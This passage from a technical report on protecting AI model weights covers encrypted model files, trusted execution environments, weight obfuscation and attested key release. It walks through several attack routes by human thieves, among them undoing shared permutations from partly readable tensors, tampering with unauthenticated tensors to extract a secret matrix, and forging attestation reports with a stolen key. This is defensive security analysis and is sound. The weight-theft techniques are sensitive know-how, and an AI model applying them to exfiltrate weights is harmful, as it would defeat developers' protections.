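| BumbleBee | Two parties, MPC and homomorphic | 7 billion | 832 s per new token |
| PUMA | Three parties, MPC | 7 billion | 164 s per new token |
| SIGMA | Two parties and a helper, MPC | 7 to 13 billion | 23 to 38 s per pass, without preparation |

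At 100 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take nearly three hours. SIGMA's time is much shorter, but it excludes preparation, when a trusted helper must supply 255 to 419 GB of random data for each query. PUMA's parties exchange 2.1 GB per token over a very fast network.

The table gives only a rough idea of which system is fastest. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found just one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The systems in the other pairs differed in ways such as the number of parties, the changes they made to the model or the overheads they counted.

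The maximum model size has grown more slowly than speed. None of the 62 systems ran a model larger than 13 billion parameters with full cryptographic protection and all parameters in use, and that record dates from 2024. One system ran a 70-billion-parameter model, but encrypted only part of the computation. Das and colleagues estimate that generating each token at that size with full protection would take between two minutes and several hours, compared with tens of milliseconds without it.

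### Choosing between them

| Defence | Attacker it stops | Slowdown | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloakLM | Hinders someone who reads the bus or GPU memory from outside | None measurable during generation | The host's operating system, hypervisor, driver and firmware |
| Restricted buffer | Other programs, and administrators if Linux is locked down | Probably only during loading | The Linux kernel, the boot process, the inference program and TrustZone |
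| Homomorphic encryption, with the model on the developer's server | A customer with full control of their own machine | 1,000 to 100,000 times | The developer's own server |
| Two-party MPC | A customer with full control of their own machine, who follows the protocol | 1,000 to 100,000 times | The cryptography and, in most systems, the customer's good behaviour |

Of these methods, only cryptography protects the parameters from a customer who controls their own machine, but it requires the developer to take part in every request. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that the provider has to run the protocol in every cryptographic system it covers. A developer who has to be online anyway could protect the parameters just as well with an ordinary API, at normal speed.

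Cryptography adds privacy for the customer. Some customers want the model on site only to protect their data. With homomorphic encryption, they could send the developer encrypted data instead, and the developer would not have to ship the model. At present this could suit a customer with a few short, valuable queries and plenty of time, but not one who wants a chatbot. It also would not help a customer who needs the model to work offline.

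## Are the two protections independent?

A developer who encrypts the model file and also protects the model in memory hopes that the two measures together give more protection than either alone. Engineers call two measures orthogonal when either can change without affecting the other.

Researchers in this field have used it for other pairs of problems. Wang and colleagues call side-channel and cryptographic attacks orthogonal to the concern of TZ-LLM, and leave them to other defences. Zhou and colleagues use the word for attacks on hardware, such as snooping on the PCIe bus, because Collapse needs only the disguised weights. Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM as "complementary" to confidential computing. Zhu and colleagues don't call CryptoTensors orthogonal to anything. The claim that encrypted distribution and runtime protection are orthogonal therefore has to stand on its own, and it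 rests on four premises:

1. They act on different states of the parameters.
2. Neither relies on the other.
3. Combining them weakens neither.
4. Together they make theft harder than either does alone.

### Different states, except during loading

File encryption protects the model in transit and at rest, and runtime protection covers it in use. The two are independent to the extent that a developer can switch to another encrypted format without changing how well a TEE protects its memory, or move to a newer TEE without changing the ciphertext on disk.

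It fails during loading, when some program has to decrypt the model. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a paper about a Google app that runs AI models on Android phones, explains how an attacker with full control of a phone can attach an instrumentation tool to the function that loads the model and copy the model as it enters the inference program. Most inference programs are open source, so the function is easy to find. The method also works when an app downloads the model for each use and never stores it. A runtime protection that starts only after loading would not prevent this attack.

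The order of the steps therefore matters. TZ-LLM reads ciphertext into ordinary memory, locks that memory, and only then decrypts. If it decrypted before locking, Linux could copy the parameters in between, even though the file was encrypted and the memory ended up locked. The CryptoTensors loader decrypts into whatever memory its process uses, so it avoids this exposure only if it runs inside the TEE.

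Loading can also happen many times. CryptoTensors decrypts each tensor when a program first accesses it. TZ-LLM returns memory to the phone between requests, so it may have to decrypt gigabytes again for the next one.

In a large data centre, parameters may be sent over the network again after decryption. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts traffic within a connected group of GPUs, but not traffic on the Ethernet or InfiniBand links between racks. If one server decrypts the model and forwards the plaintext to another rack, neither protection covers it in transit. The developer can avoid this by sending ciphertext to every server and decrypting it inside each server's TEE.

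With TransLinkGuard, the runtime defence also protects the model at rest. The developer locks the weights by shuffling them before shipping the model, so the file on disk contains the same locked weights as the GPU's memory. An attacker who intercepts the loader also gets only locked weights.

### Whether either needs the other

TZ-LLM can't protect a model without file encryption. TrustZone protects memory, but Linux manages the flash storage and can read every file on it. If the model file were in plaintext, the phone's owner could bypass the TEE by copying the file from storage. The same is true of a confidential server whose owner controls the disk.

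File encryption depends less on runtime protection, because it works by itself against a thief who has only the file. But it stops working against the machine's owner the first time the model loads. Li and colleagues, comparing TransLinkGuard with older methods, credit model encryption with keeping unauthorised people out before inference, but not with protecting the model while it runs or controlling individual requests.

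The premise is therefore false for a TEE that holds the whole model. It is closer to true for TransLinkGuard, which can ship its locked weights without further encryption. If the TEE instead locks the weights on the device, the original weights have to reach it encrypted.

### Shared points of failure

Two protections can depend on each other and still fail separately. A single flaw that defeats both is a greater danger to the developer, and it is most likely to occur in how keys are handled.

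An attacker who took over the TEE's operating system in TZ-LLM would get both the parameters in memory and the key to the file. If the developer used the same key for the next release, the attacker could decrypt that release too, even on a phone with a repaired TEE. On a server, an attacker could also get the key by forging attestation reports, as in TEE.fail.

A simpler mistake can have the same effect. According to its documentation, the CryptoTensors library can read keys from environment variables and files, among other sources. An environment variable is a setting that a program receives when it starts. If the untrusted operating system passes the master key into a TEE this way, the machine's owner can read the key on its way in and decrypt the model file directly, even if the TEE protects its memory perfectly.

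Both protections also depend on digital signatures. Anyone who could forge the developer's signature on a CryptoTensors header could write a new policy under which the key broker releases the key to any machine. Zhu and colleagues used Ed25519, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and Intel and AMD sign their attestation reports with a different elliptic-curve scheme. Both schemes are secure only as long as the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves stays hard to solve. A fast solution would let an attacker forge the policy or the report, and either forgery could be enough to get the key.

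### Whether the combination can weaken either

Encrypting a whole file of disguised weights should not make the disguise easier to undo. A thief who has the disguised weights can already encrypt them with their own key, so any attack that used the ciphertext would be possible without the developer's encryption.

Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for combinations of disguises. Under certain conditions, an attacker who can break the combination can also break each of its parts. Roughly, the attacker must be able to imitate everything the other part would have added to the observations. The attacker can do this when each part has its own random secrets, but may not be able to when the parts share secrets.

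A developer can safely change the master key of a CryptoTensors file, because someone without any of the keys learns nothing from having several ciphertexts. But if the developer disguises the weights with all new secrets for each release, as good encryption practice would suggest, each release could give the customer another version to compare in an attack like Collapse.

### Readable tensors as a key to the others

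Partial encryption poses a more direct risk. Suppose a developer leaves some tensors unencrypted in a CryptoTensors file, and the device's TEE then disguises all the tensors before sending them to the GPU. The device's owner can see each unencrypted tensor both in its original form in the file and in its disguised form in the GPU's memory.

This would be harmless if every tensor had its own secrets, because the owner would recover only tensors that were already readable. But TransLinkGuard uses the same permutation for several tensors in a layer, including the query matrix *W_q*, the value matrix *W_v* and the short lists of numbers used in normalisation.

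Suppose *W_q* is readable in the file and has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). In the GPU's memory, its rows are (3, 4) and (1, 2), so the owner can tell that the secret permutation swaps the two rows. The developer encrypted *W_v* in the file, but in the GPU's memory only the same permutation disguises it, and its rows there are (7, 5) and (6, 8). The owner swaps them back and recovers the original, (6, 8) and (7, 5), without decrypting anything.

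A full-size matrix is no harder, because a row of 4,096 numbers is almost certain to be unique. Even the normalisation lists could reveal the order. A developer might leave them unencrypted because each contains only a few thousand numbers. The owner could then match the values in the readable list with those in the shuffled one, and only the positions of repeated values would remain uncertain. CoreGuard uses one permutation for all its locked layers, so a single readable matrix from any of them could unlock them all.

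LoRO has a related problem. It disguises weights by adding a mask matrix to them, so the owner can recover the mask exactly by subtracting the readable tensor from the disguised one. In the earlier small-matrix example, subtracting the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) from (4, 3) and (9, 6) gives the mask's rows, (3, 1) and (6, 2). LoRO builds the masks for all its layers from a few shared factors, so each recovered mask would narrow down the possible masks on the encrypted tensors.

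These attacks are inferences from the designs, not published results. The closest evidence is *MirageNet* (2026), which describes how an attacker can find disguised weights by their similarity to public ones, then recover them with simple linear transformations. A readable original would be a better reference than a related public model because it matches exactly, and it would also be available for models trained from scratch. Those models have no public relative, which other attacks on the exchange between TEE and accelerator typically need, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. Partial encryption could supply part of that reference by leaving some of the original weights readable.

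The developer can prevent the comparison by disguising the weights before encrypting them, as long as the disguise doesn't change afterwards. The readable tensors in the file then have the same disguised form as they do in memory. Encrypting every tensor also works, but it makes loading slower.

### Readable tensors as a way to change the model

Partial encryption can also undermine a TEE that holds the whole model. The unencrypted tensors in the file have no authentication tags, so the owner can alter them.

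Suppose the developer has encrypted only one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The owner edits the readable tensors so that the other layers do little but pass numbers along. The altered model takes a list of numbers chosen by the owner, multiplies it by the secret matrix inside the TEE, and returns the product as scores. A list with a single 1 and 4,095 zeros would return one row of the matrix. After a few thousand such inputs, the owner would have the whole matrix.

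This is also an inference. Activation functions and normalisation would complicate the calculation, and the attack would take far longer if the TEE returned only the chosen token, not the scores. A simple remedy is for the TEE to check the contents of all tensors, including the unencrypted ones, before using them. TZ-LLM already checks the parameters it loads against a checksum.

### What the readable header gives away

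The header of a CryptoTensors file is readable even when the developer encrypts every tensor. It shows the tensors' names, shapes and number types, and which ones the developer encrypted, so an attacker can see where the valuable changes probably are. It also contains the address of the key broker. The policy lists the conditions for getting the key, so an attacker can learn which device identifier or attestation result to imitate.

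None of this should weaken a TEE's protection, which doesn't depend on hiding the architecture. The header's list of tensor sizes also overlaps with what TZ-LLM already reveals to Linux when it requests memory.

CloakLM works by hiding where each tensor is. Jain and colleagues designed it for an attacker who already knows the architecture, so the names and shapes add little. Such an attacker also can't use the authentication tags to check whether a reassembled tensor is correct, because computing a tag requires that tensor's key.

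The contents of readable tensors would help a thief much more. If 90% of the 8 GB model's parameters were readable in the file, the thief could recognise their pages in a memory dump and set them aside. The thief would then have to order only about 400 of the nearly 4,000 pages, and the header would show which tensors those pages belonged to.

### How much stronger the combination is

Suppose a thief can steal a model either by copying its file or by copying it from memory, and each of these routes has a 30% chance of success. The numbers are invented, but they show how the protections interact. If the routes are independent, the thief fails only when both fail. With chances *p* and *q*, the overall chance of theft is

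*1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)*.

| Copying the file | Copying from memory | Overall chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% |
| 3% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 30% |
| 3% | 3% | 6% |

File encryption that cuts the first figure to 3% still leaves the thief with a 32% chance of stealing the parameters. Making the encryption ten times stronger lowers this only to 30%, while adding memory protection to the original encryption lowers it to 6%. A developer who already encrypts the file properly therefore gains far more from runtime protection than from stronger encryption.

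The calculation leaves out every other way to steal the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training a large model involves many teams, which gives many people access to the weights. It recommends several layers of defence, including strict access control and encrypted processing. If a thief also had a 30% chance of getting the model from the developer's staff or servers, the overall chance of theft would rise from 6% to 34%.

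The arithmetic is different when a thief has to get past two barriers on the same route. Someone who steals an encrypted TransLinkGuard file, for example, has to decrypt it and then undo the permutations. If the thief has a 30% chance of passing each barrier, and the two are independent, the chances multiply:

*0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09*, or 9%.

This result depends heavily on the two protections being independent. If whatever defeats one also defeats the other, the chance goes back up to 30%. Sun and colleagues found an example among the phone apps they examined. The app ran its model in a customised browser window, where an encrypted script, loaded while the app was running, decrypted the model. The researchers' standard extraction method failed, but they found the plaintext model in a dump of the app's memory. Like the loan app that encrypted its models twice, this app had made its files harder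 to study, but searching its memory bypassed every layer at once.

Independence matters less when the protections block separate routes to theft. If each route has a 3% chance of succeeding, the overall chance of theft is between 3% and 6%, however closely the two routes are linked. The benefit of covering both is therefore fairly reliable, provided the 3% figures account for shared weaknesses such as a stolen key.

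### The four attackers

The routes that matter depend on the attacker. In the table below, runtime protection means a TEE that holds the whole model. Without file encryption, the model is stored on the disk in plaintext. "Both" assumes that the developer encrypts every tensor and decryption happens inside the TEE.

The combination matters most against the machine's owner, who could easily copy the model if only one protection were in place. File encryption makes no difference against another tenant of the server, who has no access to the file.

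Without file encryption, a design such as TransLinkGuard would do better than the table suggests, because the file would contain locked weights. But if the developer had fine-tuned a public model, a thief could put those weights back in order with one of the published attacks. File encryption would still stop a thief who had only the file, but it would not stop the owner, who can read the locked weights in the GPU's memory.

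| Attacker | No protection | File encryption alone | Runtime protection alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with only the file | Copies the model | Gets useless ciphertext | Copies the model | Gets useless ciphertext |
| Owner controlling the operating system | Copies the model from disk or memory | Copies it from memory after loading | Copies it from disk | Fails unless the TEE or the handling of keys has a flaw |
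| Other tenant of a server | May find leftovers in GPU memory, or indirect traces | The same as with no protection | Finds indirect traces at most | Finds indirect traces at most |
| Person with physical access | Copies the model from disk, memory or the PCIe bus | Copies it from memory or the bus while it runs | Copies it from disk | Can read a phone's unencrypted memory; on a server, needs an attack such as TEE.fail |

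## Releasing the key only to a protected runtime

File encryption and a TEE protect a model from the machine's owner only if the decryption key reaches the TEE without passing through software the owner can read. The developer has to send the key to a site it can't inspect, in response to a network request that any program could have sent. In attested key release, the broker therefore requires hardware evidence about the program that sent the request, and encrypts its reply so that only that program can read it.

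A reference architecture from NVIDIA uses this exchange to let developers keep control of models that run on a customer's own servers. The model arrives fully encrypted, and the inference program can read it only in protected memory and only after the broker has accepted the evidence. The design, last updated in June 2026, includes a worked implementation with the security company Fortanix.

### From the challenge to the sealed key

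Suppose the 8 GB model will run on a customer's server that has a TDX virtual machine and one NVIDIA GPU. The developer builds the virtual machine's image, including the inference program, and calculates its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image. The broker receives the master key and a policy listing the approved measurement, while the customer receives the image and the encrypted model.

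NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the exchange that follows and ends it with an unspecified secure channel. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, fills that gap with a transport key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, outlines OPAQUE's version. Together they give these steps:

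1. The virtual machine starts and generates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory. The public one is the transport key, which anyone may see.
2. The virtual machine contacts the broker, which replies with a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
3. The virtual machine combines the challenge and the transport key into a fingerprint. The processor puts this fingerprint in a report next to the virtual machine's measurement, and signs the report with its attestation key. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its own, tied to the same challenge.
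4. The broker checks the evidence against its policy.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts, or "seals", the master key with the transport key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine opens the reply with its private key, decrypts the model in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

In symbols, the two important messages are

*report = Sign(A, m, hash(n, P))*

*reply = Seal(P, M)*

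where *A* is the processor's attestation key, *m* the measurement, *n* the challenge, *P* the transport key and *M* the master key. The broker chose *n* and receives *P* along with the report, so it can recompute the fingerprint. If someone on the way had replaced *P* with a key of their own, the fingerprints would differ. A restarted virtual machine generates a new pair of keys, so a reply recorded during one launch is useless in the next.

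In step 4, the broker checks that the signature is valid, that the certificates behind it lead back to the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked them. It compares the challenge and the measurement with the values it expects. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU settings.

### What fails without each step

| Missing step | What the machine's owner can do |
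|---|---|
| Attestation | Request the key from an ordinary program with a valid password |
| Exact measurement | Run a different program in a genuine TEE and have it save the model |
| Challenge | Send an old report that no longer describes the machine |
| Transport key | Forward a genuine report from an approved machine and read the reply |
| GPU evidence | Attach a GPU with its protection switched off and copy the weights from its memory |
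| Revocation check | Use an attestation key that the manufacturer has already withdrawn |

The transport key is the least obvious of these. Without it, a customer could run an approved virtual machine on one computer and an ordinary program on another. The ordinary program could request a challenge, pass it to the virtual machine, and send the virtual machine's genuine report to the broker. The broker would then send its reply to the ordinary program. If the report includes a transport key, the program still receives the reply but can't open it.

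Brokers differ in how many of these checks they make. *Key Release*, an online guide to confidential computing, ranks them on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the broker relies on | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| K0 | Passwords, network location or an operator's approval | Nobody checks whether a TEE is running |
| K1 | A genuine TEE running software that the developer has signed | Anyone who steals the signing key can approve other software |
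| K2 | The cloud provider's own verification | The developer can't inspect how the provider verifies the evidence |
| K3 | Exact measurements, which the broker verifies itself | The reply may go to a different session |
| K4 | Exact measurements and the session's identity | The hardware and the approved software still have to be sound |

The guide describes K0 as the usual practice today, even in systems sold as confidential, though it offers no survey to support this. A server at K0 may have a working TEE that does nothing to protect the model, because the server's owner can request the key from outside the TEE.

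Even an exact measurement only identifies the software and doesn't establish that it is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, the owner can call it inside a genuine TEE. The ordinary CryptoTensors library can write an unencrypted file, so a developer would have to remove or block that function, along with any remote login and debugging tools, before approving an image that contains the library.

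The measurement may also leave out the program that receives the key. Kubernetes, a common system for running many programs on shared servers, runs each program in a package called a container and groups related containers into pods. A pod usually starts after the virtual machine has booted, so it is missing from the report, which covers only what the processor measured at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that two pods on one machine therefore have identical attestations. A broker that checked only the launch measurement would release one pod's secrets to the other. The company had to give each pod its own identity without trusting Kubernetes' central controller, which could deliberately misidentify pods. Its broker now refuses to release the key to a pod that has a different image or starts the approved image with different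 arguments.

### Policies that the customer's own software checks

A policy protects the model only if the party that evaluates it can withhold the key. CryptoTensors' local policy doesn't protect the model because the customer can replace the loader that evaluates it. The remote policy does, but only when its conditions concern facts that hardware has signed. If a policy requires a particular device identifier and an ordinary loader reports it, a modified loader can report the same identifier from any machine. Such a condition may do little more than stop a customer from accidentally installing the model on extra machines.

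The broker also needs its own record, made in advance, of which developer's key belongs to which model, so that it applies the right developer's policy. Otherwise, a customer could write a lenient policy, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request, and all the signatures would be valid.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

WCM handles this by fixing the policy at the broker. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker stores the identity of the approved manifest and ignores any other manifest a customer sends, even if it is properly signed.

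The conditions include a list of accepted measurements for the serving software and the hardware evidence the broker requires, including whether the GPU must also attest. A developer can also link the manifest to a separate signature that records where the weights came from. Every update to the serving software produces a new measurement, so the builder and custodian have to approve each update before the customer can install it. If an update fixes a security flaw, they should also remove the old measurement from the list, because otherwise the owner could reinstall the flawed version and still get the key.

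Authorisation under WCM expires, so the protected program has to renew it at set intervals or else stop answering and erase its copy of the key. Siddique warns in the Agentic AI Foundation article that developers have to build this into the serving program themselves and find a suitable source of time. If the program took the time from the untrusted operating system, the owner could presumably delay the expiry by holding back the clock. He also notes that changing a status in Python code doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory. The program also has to clear the 8 GB of decrypted parameters that are in the GPU's memory by then.

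According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of the software kit also produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps outsiders check that the published program matches its source code. The hardware trials show that the exchange works with genuine attestation reports, but OPAQUE ran them itself, and a successful exchange is not evidence that the scheme would withstand an attacker.

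The public demonstration tests much less. It runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, without a TEE, using made-up evidence and a placeholder key. In the run Siddique describes, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one because that measurement was not on the list. The demonstration also leaves out the sealed delivery of the key, so it doesn't test the step that prevents a forwarded report from working.

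WCM's test suite has the same limitation. Its 91 checks are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release of the key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models, presumably one per level in that order. All 91 pass, but the certificates behind the processor evidence are synthetic, and none of the checks verifies a GPU's signature. A broker could therefore pass the whole suite and still handle GPU evidence wrongly. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the exact machine the customer plans to use.

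### Who runs the broker

The easiest broker to set up is a cloud provider's key service. Amazon's, for example, checks a protected program's measurements before releasing a key. *Key Release* places this service at K2 because the developer has to take Amazon's verification on trust. That is reasonable for a developer who already trusts the provider with the machine. A cloud key service doesn't help when the model runs in the customer's own building, unless the hardware there can produce evidence that the service accepts.

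Trustee, an open broker from the Confidential Containers project, lets the developer read the verification code, run it and choose the measurements. The guide puts it at K3 or K4, depending on the configuration. But the developer has to operate the service and keep its lists of approved firmware and software current. A mistake in those lists could lock out every customer or let in an outdated system. WCM standardises the conditions but still leaves this work to the custodian.

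The key is safest with a broker on the developer's own servers, but the customer then needs a network connection for every launch and renewal. For customers who can't accept that, NVIDIA has the developer upload the keys and the policy to a key-management system on the customer's premises. Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy, which is much harder to ensure there because the customer has physical access to the machine that holds the master key. Confidential AI runs its broker inside a separate protected virtual machine. This keeps the customer's software out, but a hardware attack that works on the model's server would probably work on the broker's too, and might expose the keys to several models at once.

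Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) gives general guidance but doesn't specify a file format or broker. It recommends releasing the key only after attestation of the machine and its software, and after checking the provenance of the weights and other components. The broker needs both kinds of evidence because either the machine or the model could be compromised while the other passes its check. Microsoft also says the computer that built the model package should supply its own evidence. WCM's optional link to a model signature provides some of this evidence, but a signature alone doesn't show whether the computer that made it was secure.

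Microsoft also treats a release as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. It acknowledges that access can't be revoked live on machines without a connection, and advises running risky operations only on hardware that can protect the model and provide acceptable evidence, and delaying them otherwise. The interval between renewals limits both how long a customer can work offline and how quickly a developer can withdraw access, so a customer who wants months offline and a developer who wants to withdraw access within a day can't both have their way.

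### Three ways to combine the layers

The attested exchange works differently with each of the runtime protections described earlier. The table shows where a program can read the original parameters on the customer's machine, assuming the developer has encrypted every tensor.

| Combination | Where the original parameters are readable | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file opened in a server TEE | The virtual machine's private memory | Usually during loading |
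| | GPU memory | Until the model stops, possibly months |
| Encrypted file opened on a phone as it computes | The TEE's part of main memory | One request, or longer for the layers it keeps |
| Obfuscated weights, then encrypted | Nowhere, if the developer obfuscated them before shipping | Never, unless an attacker undoes the disguise |

#### A server

The loader on a server has to run inside the virtual machine, so that the ciphertext and the key are together only there. Once the GPU has the parameters, the virtual machine no longer needs its own copy or the master key, so the loader should erase both. The CryptoTensors library keeps each decrypted tensor for reuse, so a developer might have to change that behaviour. The copy in the GPU has to stay, and Microsoft lists an unprotected accelerator path among the places where a privileged host could read decrypted weights. The broker should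 therefore require evidence from the GPU as well as the processor.

A server needs the key again after every restart. If it can't reach the broker, the model stays down, so customers have a reason to want the broker nearby.

#### A phone

TZ-LLM decrypts the parameters as the model needs them, so the decrypted copy is often incomplete and short-lived. But that copy sits in unencrypted memory, and the device's owner can wait and choose when to read the memory chips.

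The phone's TEE releases the stored model key locally, so a developer could require an attested exchange only once, when the user installs the model. The model would then launch offline, but the developer could not control later launches unless the TEE also enforced an expiry date.

#### Obfuscated weights

A developer who combines a design like TransLinkGuard with file encryption must deliver two secrets. The file key decrypts the file into obfuscated weights, and the obfuscation secret lets the TEE correct the results. Only the obfuscation secret needs the attested exchange, because the decrypted file goes to an untrusted GPU anyway. For the same reason, the broker does not need to check evidence from the GPU, so this works with the ordinary GPUs these designs target.

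The obfuscation secret is small. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, assume that each of the 32 layers has one permutation of 14,336 positions and one of 4,096, and that a position takes two bytes:

32 × (14,336 + 4,096) × 2 = 1,179,648 bytes,

or about 1.2 MB, compared with about 8 GB for the weights. The masks for the data come on top of this, unless the TEE generates them itself.

Even a perfect key exchange does not stop the published attacks on fine-tuned models, because the device's owner can carry them out by copying the obfuscated weights from the GPU, without needing the TEE's secrets.

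### Loading costs and costs per token

The combination slows a model at two different times. Attestation, fetching the key and decrypting the file delay each launch. A protected GPU, or repeated exchanges with a TEE, delay each token:

*extra time = a × launches + b × tokens*

where *a* is the added time per launch and *b* the added time per token. For a server that runs for weeks, *a* hardly matters: the 86 seconds that CryptoTensors added for its largest model in Transformers are about 0.003% of a month. A phone that reloads the model for each request pays *a* every time, so TZ-LLM's designers worked mainly on hiding it. With obfuscated weights, decrypting the file is also a launch cost, but the TEE has to join in for every token.

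NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives recent figures for *b* on a server. The company ran Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on a B300 system under Intel TDX, with protection on and then off. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long.

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
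| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 tests reached that. The average loss was 3.9%, or about 28 hours of output over a month. That loss is still small, but the tests used recent fixes to the inference software, and Yin and Wang's results on the same type of GPU show that performance depends heavily on such details.

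Adding CryptoTensors' loading time to NVIDIA's throughput loss would not give a reliable estimate of the combined overhead, because the two figures come from different models, machines and software, and neither team used the other's protection. The layers also affect each other. CryptoTensors spends most of its loading time copying data, and inside a protected virtual machine each copy would pass through memory encryption. The parameters would then cross an encrypted bus to the GPU, and Yin and Wang found that the speed of this step depends heavily on the loader. The combined overhead could therefore be higher than the sum, but it could also be lower, because a loader can decrypt one tensor while it sends another to the GPU, much as TZ-LLM overlaps decryption with computation.

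Only a measurement of the whole chain would settle this. For phones, Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests of TZ-LLM come close, running from an encrypted file to generated text, but they didn't include a remote broker.

There appears to be no equivalent from 2026 for servers. NVIDIA's benchmark covers only the time after the model has loaded. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds nothing to later requests. That is plausible, but the company doesn't say how long attestation takes or how long the server needs to open an encrypted file. A useful test would start from a stopped machine, include the broker's reply and the decryption, and run until the model had answered a fixed set of prompts. The same machine would then repeat the run with an unencrypted file and no TEE.

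### A stolen attestation key

The exchange depends on the processor's attestation key *A* never leaving the chip. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail have extracted such keys from current Intel processors. An attacker who has one no longer needs a TEE. They write a report in software, with the approved measurement *m*, the broker's fresh challenge *n* and a transport key *P′* of their own:

*forged report = Sign(A, m, hash(n, P′))*

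The report passes every check on the processor's evidence because the signature is genuine, the challenge is new and the measurement is on the list. If the policy requires a GPU, the attacker can present evidence from a real one elsewhere, as Chuang and colleagues did. The broker then seals the master key to *P′*, and the attacker opens it in ordinary memory and decrypts the file. Pogorelec calls this a sharp limit of WCM, since a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to solve the problem.

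The theft may not show up in the broker's records either. The server needs the key after every restart, so a single forged request looks like one that follows a reboot. A developer could limit the number of releases, or accept only the processor that the customer registered. Those measures would stop someone else from using a stolen key on another machine, but a customer who extracted the key from the registered processor would still pass the checks.

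If a broker accepts any genuine processor of a given type, a key stolen from one machine can unlock every model that the broker would release to such a processor. If the weights are obfuscated, the attacker already has them in that form from the GPU and can use a forged report to get the obfuscation secret. TZ-LLM's local release doesn't depend on a report, so a forged one is useless to the attacker after installation. The attacker would instead need to steal the key protected by the phone's hardware.

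### What revocation can do

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a stolen attestation key, and brokers that check for revocation will then refuse reports signed with that key. A developer can also revoke access by removing a measurement from the policy or ending one customer's authorisation. Each of these prevents future releases of the decryption key. If authorisation must be renewed, each also stops a running model at its next renewal.

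Suppose a protected server must renew its access every hour. If the developer cancels the customer's access at 14:20, the server's renewal request fails at 15:00, and the program stops answering and erases the key and the parameters. This works because the TEE is running the program the developer approved, which includes the erasing step. Cancelling access this way is useful when a customer stops paying, or when someone finds a flaw in the serving software before anyone has exploited it.

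If a thief copied the parameters at 14:10, the cancellation has no effect on the copy. The thief can run it in an ordinary inference program that never contacts the broker or erases anything. Someone who copied only the master key and kept the encrypted file can do the same after decrypting the file.

The developer can protect the next release with new keys and repaired software. But if that release is fine-tuned from the stolen model and relies on obfuscated weights, the thief already has the reference model that attacks such as ArrowMatch need.
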